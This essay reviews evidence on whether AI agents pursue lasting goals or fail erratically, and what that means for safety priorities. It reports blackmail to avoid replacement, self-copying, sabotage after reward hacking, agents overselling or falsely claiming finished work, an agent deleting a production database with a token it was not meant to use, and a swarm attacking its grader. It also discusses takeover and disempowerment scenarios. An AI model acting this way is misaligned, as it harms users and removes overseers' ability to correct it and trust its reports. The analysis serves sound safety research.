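METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures long-horizon coherence by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes successfully 50 per cent of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. To estimate the time horizon, METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also attempted, fits a curve that relates success to human working time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

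Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold growth per year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Cotra (2026) recalled in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest measured horizon in January had been about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures come from different sets of tasks and can't be compared directly, but horizons are clearly getting longer.

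The exact numbers are much less certain than the trend. In March METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the suite contained few very long tasks and that METR had often estimated, rather than measured, how long these would take a person. According to METR (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more.

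In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in METR's figures for how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for its harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

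Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor also may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the recent growth more impressive, because models had to improve beyond the easier range to reach their current horizons.

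Completing a task half the time is a modest standard. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. With a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours, its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is

0.5<sup>*t*/27</sup>

At a constant failure rate, it would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of up to about four hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes. Real failure rates probably aren't constant, but a long plan that must not fail requires more coherence than you might infer from the headline figure.

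The longest horizons also come from tasks with clear right answers. METR's update included tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models did worse on these. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

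Tests on ordinary work had similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two in the title, which scored highest on Epoch's general index of capability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, estimates of METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times as long as on Google's. Naam derived those estimates from a general index of capability, so the comparison is stronger evidence against extrapolating from benchmarks than against METR's own measurements.

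The length of the tasks an agent can complete doesn't show whose goal it is pursuing. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, finds that this length is often limited by the surrounding software, which stores notes, runs tools and retries failed steps. The same model can handle longer tasks with better software. In such a system, a goal that lasts for 27 hours' worth of work is usually one that a user typed in, and it lasts partly because the software keeps presenting it to the model.

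### How agents lose their way

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business over a long period. The models ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee. Each task was easy, but a full run could involve more than 20 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Models misread delivery schedules, lost track of orders or got stuck on irrelevant problems. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its business as closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.

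The breakdowns had no clear link to when a model's working memory filled up, so simple forgetting doesn't explain them. The study is also dated, since it predates every model in METR's latest update. Andon Labs, which created the test, reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did far better in a later version, but also that it fixed prices with competitors and failed to pay a refund it had promised. The instructions had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so it was ruthlessly pursuing a goal that people had assigned.

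An agent may also keep working but gradually change its goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some extent. Drift was associated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text, which suggests that agents drifted because of what they had just been reading and doing, not because of a private aim. These models are also old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

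More recently, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined the steps within 2,518 runs of coding, computer use and biological data analysis by agents built on Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and other models. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. After making one, agents solved the task only 30.5 per cent of the time, and in 38.5 per cent of cases they never noticed the mistake. Coding agents often recovered without recognising their mistake, because error messages and tests guided them back to a working approach. Agents operating a computer more often noticed the problem but did not recover.

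A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after an error as after a correct step. Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors spread, but part of this ratio could come from mixing easy and hard runs. Suppose half the runs have errors in 2 per cent of their steps and the other half in 60 per cent, and no error causes another. A step that follows an error probably belongs to a hard run, so it will be wrong about 58 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent for a step that follows a correct one, a ratio of about 3. The runs would have to differ far more in difficulty to produce a ratio of 11, so some real spreading seems likely.

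Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or combining several jobs into one. In more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude, planning mistakes and memory lapses made up a larger share of the failures as tasks got longer. For example, one agent dropped a database backup before finishing the data transfer. Another language model classified the failures, and the researchers checked its classifications against human judgements on only 40 runs. Their method also makes tasks more complicated as it lengthens them, so it cannot fully separate the effects of length and complexity.

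These failures are compatible with rapidly growing time horizons, because an agent can complete much longer tasks than its predecessors and still break down near the limit of its ability, where developers and researchers tend to test it. The failures also don't look like the result of a hidden goal. An agent with a hidden goal would probably recover from accidents that interfered with it, and depart from its instructions in a similar direction each time.

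### Aims that nobody assigned

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models for instrumental convergence. They compared models trained heavily by reinforcement learning with models trained mainly on human ratings, expecting the first group to be more inclined to seek means such as self-preservation. They reported cases in which a model given the task of making money tried to copy itself. Copying was not part of the task but could have helped the model complete it, so the result bears on instrumental goals, not on whether the model had a final goal of its own. A model may also respond to an imagined scenario about AI by repeating behaviour common in such stories.

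Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave 16 models a harmless business goal and control of email at fictional companies. The researchers then told some models that the company planned to replace them, gave others evidence that its direction conflicted with their goal, or did both. Models from every developer sometimes responded with harmful acts such as blackmail. In one version that combined both, Claude Opus 4 did so 96 per cent of the time.

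When the goal conflict drove the behaviour, the model was defending an aim that the researchers had given it. When the threat of replacement alone was enough, the behaviour looked more like a preference for survival that nobody had assigned. But the researchers had designed the scenarios so that causing harm was almost the only way to avoid the threat, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The models may have been playing a role in a scenario that was obviously fictional. However, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail much more often when it concluded that the situation was real than when it concluded that it was a test, which counts against that explanation. Even so, a single episode cannot show whether a preference for survival would last beyond it.

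Researchers have used experiments on reward hacking to study where unintended aims might come from. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real training tasks that were vulnerable to them. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. When it worked on the code of a safety research project, it attempted sabotage in about 12 per cent of cases. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in conversation but not reliably in tasks where it acted as an agent.

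This is the best evidence that training for one narrow thing can produce much broader misconduct, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chosen tasks where cheating would work. When the training instructions included a sentence saying that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but showed far less misconduct elsewhere. A model with a fixed hidden goal should not have been so sensitive to that sentence.

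### A mixture of motives that favours looking successful

In ordinary use, the closest thing to a general unintended aim may be to appear to have done well. Redwood Research's 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems, stop early and claim to have finished. On very difficult tasks, they often cheat without making that clear. The author saw this mostly on large tasks whose results are hard to check, and much less on routine programming.

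The essay calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking", but attributes most of it to a "kludge of motivations that perform well in training". The author does not believe the models have a coherent misaligned goal or are deliberately sabotaging their work. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, often left out the hardest parts of a research project and reported the rest as if it were complete. When the author asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it had not. A system with a consistent goal of appearing successful would presumably have kept up the pretence.

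Training could produce this behaviour without anyone wanting it. Suppose a model succeeds half the time when it attempts the hardest part of a task and fails visibly the rest of the time, while a grader overlooks a missing part 70 per cent of the time. The model will then pass more often if it silently leaves the part out than if it tries. Redwood Research suspects that poor grading of hard-to-check work is the main cause, though models may sometimes stop early because they have learned to finish before they run out of room for text.

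The essay relies mainly on one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in long autonomous runs, which differ from typical use. It does not measure how often the problems occur, and in many of the examples the author could not tell how far the model was unwilling to do the work and how far it was unable. Rahman and colleagues provide some independent support, having found a recurring group of agents that fabricated success instead of achieving it. Newer models may have improved. The author gave about a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty, but expected similar problems to persist where even experts struggle to check the work.

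Anthropic's research on personas, the characters that a model presents, may explain why such tendencies spread. *Persona Vectors* (2025) identified patterns in the internal activity of two openly available models that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. Strengthening a pattern made the model show more of the trait, and measuring it helped the researchers predict how a set of training data would change the model's character.

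Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) proposes that a language model first learns from human writing to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, a model rewarded for cheating also learns something about the character it is playing, and a character who cheats at work might also sabotage a colleague. If the instructions permit the cheating, it isn't evidence of bad character. This would explain the effect of the one-sentence change in the reward hacking experiment.

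The explanation fits the evidence well, though it is easier to use it to explain experimental results than to predict them. It may also become less accurate if developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever behaviour works, whether or not it suits a recognisable human character. On the question of goals, it mainly implies that a model can have broad dispositions without pursuing a particular outcome. For example, a dishonest character may tell different lies for different reasons in every conversation.

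### Recurring tendencies and lasting goals

Such a disposition can still persist across conversations, even if nothing carries over from one to the next, because training stores it in the parameters that every copy of the model shares. Apparent-success-seeking persists in this way, but it is not a lasting goal because, as far as anyone has shown, the model tries to look successful at its current task without planning to look successful later. Redwood Research thinks training might extend the tendency to longer periods and broader measures of performance, which could eventually lead to a takeover.

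Evidence of a lasting goal would be much stronger if a model pursued the same unassigned aim across many unrelated tasks, gave up success at those tasks to advance it, and returned to it after interruptions. No study described here found that combination. The preference studies found broad rankings that persist between contexts, but mostly in answers to questions, where the model gives up nothing by acting on a preference. The time horizon studies found sustained effort, but on assigned tasks. The replacement tests found models doing harm to protect themselves, but in single episodes that researchers had designed to provoke it.

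The absence of such evidence is informative about current models because they are still poor at much of what hiding a long-term aim would require, such as noticing their own mistakes over a long run. It will become less informative as they improve. Models' time horizons are also doubling every few months, so a model that did acquire an unintended aim, from a bad grader or an unlucky choice of character, could pursue it for much longer than its predecessors could.

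## How could capable but incoherent AI cause a catastrophe?

AI systems that never acquired lasting goals of their own would not behave like the paperclip maximiser, but they could still do great harm. Sohl-Dickstein compared the risks from AI with no consistent goal to "industrial accidents or misinformation", and Hägele and colleagues predict that AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents. Such accidents range from a spoiled batch of paint to the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Even Bhopal did not threaten humanity as a whole, so anyone who expects an erratic AI system to do so has to explain how the damage would spread.

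### An error that nobody can undo

An agent that runs critical equipment could do permanent damage with a single mistake. The owners of a chemical plant might let an agent open and close valves without asking anyone, because waiting for approval is slow. If the agent misinterpreted an odd sensor reading, it might vent a tank to relieve pressure that wasn't there, and the gas could drift over a town.

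The agent might have chosen correctly on 999 other attempts, but it gets only one, so nobody can average its attempts as they can with exam answers. The agent could still compare several proposed actions before taking one, which would help with misreadings that vary between proposals but not with one it makes every time.

A much smaller accident of this kind happened on 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, a company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it in a social media post (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). A coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in a test copy of the company's system when it found that a login credential did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway,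 the company that hosted the data. The command deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds.

The agent's instructions warned it against destructive commands that nobody had asked for. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. A model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything it has done, so this one is weak evidence of what went wrong. But Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, gives a similar account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else. Neither account shows whether the agent would have made the same mistake on a second attempt, so it is unclear whether the error was erratic or systematic.

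The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. In another case, an agent reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show, erasing months of work (Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). Both accidents fell far short of catastrophe. The first disrupted one small company and its customers for a few days, and the second delayed a television show.

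### Small faults in tightly coupled systems

The agent's guess would have done little damage without several other faults. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted data immediately. The same command made the backups appear to be gone, so for more than a day Crane believed the newest surviving copy was three months old. Each of these faults had existed for some time without anyone noticing any harm.

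In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems with two properties will have serious accidents of this kind from time to time, however careful their operators are. The first property is interactive complexity, which means that the parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone has worked out what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely stops another from teaching.

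Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. The pumps that supplied cooling water stopped, and valves left closed after maintenance blocked the backup supply. A relief valve then stuck open, while a light in the control room suggested that it had shut. From what their instruments showed, the operators reasonably thought that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

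AI agents could increase both properties. They act faster than people, which removes slack, and they may connect parts of a system that its designers thought were separate, as the PocketOS agent did with the token. Abdelwahab also observes that people who realise they have made a mistake usually stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going and sometimes make things worse. This fits the tests in which agents' errors led to further errors.

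A recent failure at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, shows that a small fault can cause nationwide disruption, though no AI agent was involved. On 13 November 2026, a newly installed router at a remote site overwhelmed the FAA's network, according to *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026). Sources quoted in *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026) described a network update that caused a reboot and a crash. The FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.

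Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages that month, and many people suspected a common cause. The government and the companies said that no evidence linked the outages to one another or to a cyberattack (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage. The closest link to AI was at the NSA, where the director of national intelligence blamed the outage on urgent patches to fix a security weakness that AI had helped to find.

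The FAA's failure also shows why tight coupling does not always kill people. Air traffic has a safe state, because aircraft can land and stay on the ground until the network works again. An electricity grid in a very cold winter, or a hospital's ventilators, cannot safely stop. A fault in an AI system would be most dangerous where it spread quickly through services like these.

### When thousands of copies fail together

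A mistake that stays in one plant or one company cannot threaten everyone, but developers can run many copies of the same model. Suppose that 10,000 copies each do one task per round, and that each has one chance in 10,000 of making a serious error. On average, one copy fails per round. If the errors are independent, the chance that no copy fails is

0.9999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.37

and ten or more will fail together in only about one round in nine million. A team that can deal with 20 failures a round will almost never face more than it can handle.

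Now suppose that the copies fail only when something affects many of them at once. This happens in one round in 5,000, and half of the copies then make a serious error. Each copy's average risk has not changed, since

1/5,000 × 1/2 = 1/10,000

but when failures come, they come 5,000 at a time. The same team would need 250 rounds to deal with them, even if the damage did not grow while it worked. Many other patterns have the same average of one failure per round:

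| Cause of the errors | How often anything goes wrong | Copies that fail at once |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | About 63% of rounds | Usually one or two |
| A trigger that affects 1% of copies | 1 round in 100 | 100 |
| A trigger that affects half the copies | 1 round in 5,000 | 5,000 |
| A trigger that affects every copy | 1 round in 10,000 | 10,000 |

Because copies of a model have identical parameters, whatever misleads one is likely to mislead others. The trigger for a shared failure might be a faulty update that the developer sends to every copy, a financial crash that they all see in the news, or a message from an attacker who has discovered wording that confuses the model. Developers could easily miss this risk. A test of a million tasks that never included the trigger would show no errors, and the model would look much safer than one whose copies failed independently at the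 same average rate.

Erratic behaviour gives some protection, because the errors of copies that fail in different ways may partly cancel out. If a trigger made 5,000 trading agents each buy or sell one unit at random, the typical imbalance between purchases and sales would be about √5,000, or 71 units. If they all sold, it would be 5,000. But if 5,000 agents each wrongly deleted a database, the losses would add up, whatever each agent was trying to do.

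A model can be unpredictable on each attempt and still fail on a large scale, and Hägele and colleagues' error-incoherence score cannot show whether its failures will coincide. In the example with a trigger that affects half the copies, each copy has an even chance of failing once the trigger occurs, so the score for that task would be 0.5. A copy that failed might well succeed on a second try, but thousands of copies would already have failed at the same moment because the trigger had raised the risk for all of them together.

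Using models from several companies would reduce the danger if they had different weaknesses. However, Hägele and colleagues cite research suggesting that models' errors become very similar as the models get larger. If this continues, using several companies' models will provide less protection than it seems to.

### A destructive aim that lasts for minutes

An agent could also adopt a destructive aim briefly. It might follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, mistake a real situation for a game, or become convinced of something absurd, as the simulated shopkeeper did when it tried to report a $2 fee to the FBI. The aim might disappear when the agent reads its next message, and other copies of the agent might not share it.

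How much the agent could do depends on how quickly it can act. Suppose the aim has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing each minute. The agent will complete an action that takes ten minutes with probability

0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35

but it has practically no chance of completing a plan that takes eight hours. Such an agent could not spend months gathering resources in secret. It could still shut down a power grid or fire a weapon, if people had already put it in charge of one. The paperclip maximiser has to gain power before it can use it, whereas a system with a short-lived aim is dangerous mainly because of the power that people have given it.

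People may also have no time to respond. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, and another allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. In at least the first case, the agent seems to have been trying to do its job. No incident described here involved an agent that both aimed at destruction for its own sake and had the means to cause it on a large scale.

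The danger should grow with capability even if aims remain brief, since a more capable system can do more before its aim lapses. A weak model that briefly aimed to spread a disease could achieve nothing. A model that could design a pathogen, order the materials and operate a laboratory would still need days or weeks, because cells take time to grow however intelligent the system is. So for the next few years, this mechanism probably depends more on what people connect AI systems to than on how intelligent those systems are.

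### Harm with no agent in charge

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described a disaster that unfolds slowly and without any malfunction, as AI systems do very well at what people trained them to do. Machine learning is best at goals that people can measure over short periods. For example, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to make people say they are satisfied than to help them live well. Institutions already tend to favour measurable goals, and Christiano expects AI to strengthen that tendency by trying vast numbers of strategies.

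In his story, automated police forces reduce complaints by hiding their failures and suppressing criticism, and companies increase their profits by manipulating customers. For a while people notice these problems and choose better measures. As the economy becomes harder to understand, they need AI to make the corrections too, and they judge that AI by another measurable goal. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because they really are getting richer for a time. A country that slows down will fall behind the others.

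In this story, the whole economy could behave rather like a paperclip maximiser, with reported satisfaction in place of paperclips, even though no machine needs a lasting goal of its own. The individual systems push steadily towards the wrong targets, so they are not a hot mess either. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, the problem is bias from a badly chosen objective, so evidence that models' other errors are erratic does little to rule it out.

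Christiano's second scenario involves systems that seek influence. Training might produce some of these by accident, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They would make themselves useful until society could no longer recover from what he calls a "correlated automation failure". It would begin when a war, natural disaster or cyberattack pushed a few automated systems into conditions unlike those in their training. Their failures would make the shock worse, pushing more systems into unfamiliar conditions, while frightened people made mistakes of their own. Erratic systems could cause the same cascade without seeking influence. Christiano thinks the key difference from a normal accident is that powerful systems would remain afterwards, still seeking influence, and people probably could not remove them.

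Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control even if no AI sought power. They observe that economies and governments need people, which is partly why they serve them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. If AI does most of the work, companies will have less reason to produce what people want, and governments will have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive to their citizens.

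Repairing one part of society may weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs. They can still buy food, but the government supporting them no longer depends on them. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but cannot influence what happens. In the worse one, people can't afford to live because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Even if each AI system did what its designers intended, either outcome could still happen, because companies and governments would still have reasons to replace people.

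This argument is more about AI lacking a single controlling goal than about incoherence. AI has to be fairly reliable before it can outcompete people at most jobs, so very erratic AI would slow the process down. A company might accept some bizarre failures if AI were much cheaper, but it would probably keep employees to deal with them.

Kulveit and colleagues may also underestimate resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds the process back. Jedlička thinks a society would be unlikely to slide towards disaster without serious opposition, because people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public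 opinion, so noticing the problem might not be enough. Their argument gives a reason why resistance could fail, but doesn't establish that it would. People's reactions could also make matters worse, because fear of AI could itself cause sudden conflict, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

### Would people notice and recover in time?

Erratic failures are usually visible, local and correctable, which is a strong reason to doubt that they could threaten everyone. Sohl-Dickstein expects incoherence to be obvious at every stage of AI development. The PocketOS accident supports this view, since the customer noticed within minutes, the host recovered the data within days, and Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours. Society would learn a great deal from thousands of such accidents.

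Irreversibility only partly answers this objection. Most permanent damage, such as the destruction of a chemical plant, is limited in extent. It threatens humanity only if it spreads by itself, like an engineered disease, or if the first serious accident is already enormous, like a nuclear war. Few AI systems would need the power to cause either, and people can decline to grant it.

Visibility helps less when a system fails quickly, because people may see the failure clearly only once it is over. They can sometimes gain time to respond by adding delays, as Railway did. Delays are harder to keep where rivals also use fast machines, as in trading or air defence, because whoever waits may lose.

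Dependence seems to be the most serious problem, because it can leave people unable to repair failures they could once have fixed. The car rental firms coped because their staff could still take bookings by hand, and because payment companies and email providers had separate records. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon take over. Those skills could disappear before AI is reliable enough to replace them. If that happened, the kind of outage that loses people a day's work in 2026 might leave a city without food.

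Greater reliability may not reduce the total number of accidents. If the rate of serious errors falls to a tenth of its previous level but people delegate a hundred times as much work, there will be ten times as many serious errors. Failures can also accumulate if they occur faster than people can repair them. If twelve serious failures occurred each day and people could repair ten, 730 would remain unrepaired after a year. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar process, in which less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until some critical event causes a catastrophe.

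Even many small accidents may not give much warning of a large one. Christiano points out that if people deal well with small failures, they may see no medium-sized ones before a very large one. Correlated errors make this more likely, because people learn little from years of isolated accidents about a trigger that has not yet occurred and would make many systems fail together.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano also described a point at which people could no longer reverse their decision to delegate. If they had handed their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want them to take it back. This assumes that the systems would resist. Merely erratic systems might not, but people who depended on them would still struggle to take the work back, because nobody else would be able to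 do it.

Working AI systems could also help repair the damage. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe, and that the slow decline in his first scenario might last only about a year before machines took over. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that this intermediate state would be unstable. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it immediately to build better AI and undo much of the harm. If they had already lost the power to do so, he expected them to lose control of the future almost completely. For accidents, Shulman's argument is strongest when failures are independent, because the copies that still work can help with those that don't, and much weaker if one trigger disables them all.

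Even a very large accident would differ from the paperclip story in its aftermath. A paperclip maximiser would have reason to pursue the survivors, since they might switch it off or build a rival, whereas a failed power grid would not act to prevent its own repair. An erratic system could plausibly contribute to a disaster that killed millions of people, but to cause extinction it would also have to reach people in remote places who depend little on machines, or start something that did. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, could be permanent without killing anyone, because people would be trying to regain control from an economy that still worked and no longer needed them.

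## Which threat model should set safety priorities?

People who expect AI to pursue wrong goals competently would spend a safety budget differently from people who expect it to blunder:

| | If AI coherently pursues a wrong goal | If AI fails incoherently |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to prevent | A system gains power for its own ends, and nobody can take it back | An erratic action does great damage, or many systems fail at once |
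| Warning signs | Models that behave better when they recognise a test; the same unassigned aim in unrelated tasks | Results that vary between attempts; near misses; mistakes that nobody caught at the time |
| Useful research | Finding hidden aims inside models; containing a model that may be hostile | Reliability testing; error recovery; failures that copies share |
| Policy | Limits on how capable AI becomes until developers can verify its aims | Limits on what people connect AI to; incident reporting; backups and manual alternatives |
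| Wasted if the model is wrong | Research into goals that do not exist, and the benefits lost by holding AI back | Work on dependability, which could make a hostile system more effective |

Looking for hidden goals that turn out not to exist wastes time and money but puts nobody in more danger. Making agents more dependable could do harm if their goals are wrong, because they would pursue those goals more dependably. People would also die if AI were held back for no good reason. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

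### Reward hacking as a systematic error

Hägele and colleagues expect AI failures to look like industrial accidents. They argue that if capable AI is more likely to be a hot mess than a coherent optimiser of the wrong goal, research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes more important relative to research on aligning and constraining a perfect optimiser.

Reward hacking and badly specified goals both produce systematic errors, which better training does not remove if the objective is faulty. Someone who believes the hot mess theory should therefore worry less about goals that nobody trained for and more about goals that developers reward by mistake.

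A 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, partly supports this advice. In Amodei's account, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task, without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to break into the "grader" scoring its performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

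Attacking a grader is reward hacking, so the incident is a reason to work on that problem. But the agents do not seem to fit the "hot mess" model, since they pursued a shared goal long enough to attack several targets. An agent that pursues a high score also has a reason to overpower whoever controls the score, just as Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stop people unplugging it. As agents become more capable, reward hacking may increasingly resemble the paperclip story.

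### Halting development or slowing it

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international agreement to halt the development of more powerful AI, with monitoring of the large collections of chips that training requires. They argue that engineers normally learn from failure, but that nobody could try again after building a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Researchers can practise only on systems too weak to take over, and nobody knows how to check which goals training has produced. If all of this is true, more safety research would not remove the need to halt development.

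In January 2026, Amodei recommended four defences that would let development continue:

- Developers should train a model to have a good character. Anthropic does this partly with a "constitution", a document of principles and values that it uses throughout the later stages of training.
- Researchers should study the model's internal workings, which might reveal how it would act in situations that nobody can test.
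- Companies should monitor models in use and publish the problems they find.
- Governments should pass laws, beginning with transparency requirements such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

He wanted stricter laws only if stronger evidence of danger emerged, because poorly targeted rules can waste time without making anyone safer and can discredit later rules.

By September he had decided that companies must slow down. AI had started to speed up the development of its successors, and the swarm incident had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement.

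*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because Amodei thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The laws he outlined would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. They would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely.

Amodei and Yudkowsky both take misaligned goals seriously, but they disagree about how much people can learn from models that are not yet dangerous. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time to prevent misalignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks current models are far more informative and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

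Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts on LessWrong as evhub, is less confident that present success will carry over. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. A slowdown would be most useful if researchers spent it studying failures that resemble those of stronger systems, such as the attack on the grader, and least useful if they spent it refining models that already behave well.

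### Mistakes without an adversary

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend, from mistakes, in which the system doesn't know that its actions will cause harm. The paper concentrates on misalignment and on deliberate misuse by people. Its lead author, Rohin Shah, has also argued that coherence theorems do not show AI to be dangerous, so a person can reject the coherence argument for AI risk and still give priority to misalignment.

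The main reason for this choice is that a mistake involves no adversary. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and backup systems, has made severe accidents rare in many industries, and it should work on AI's mistakes much as it does on people's. If a filter misses one in 1,000 of the dangerous commands an agent issues by accident, two independent filters of the same quality will both miss only one in a million. But an agent trying to get past the filters can search for a single command that both miss.

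This is a good reason to treat a deceptive system as the harder problem. It is a weaker reason to expect few catastrophic accidents, because industries such as aviation took decades to learn how to prevent them, often from crashes, and people are connecting AI to important systems much faster. Filters built from copies of the same model also fail together.

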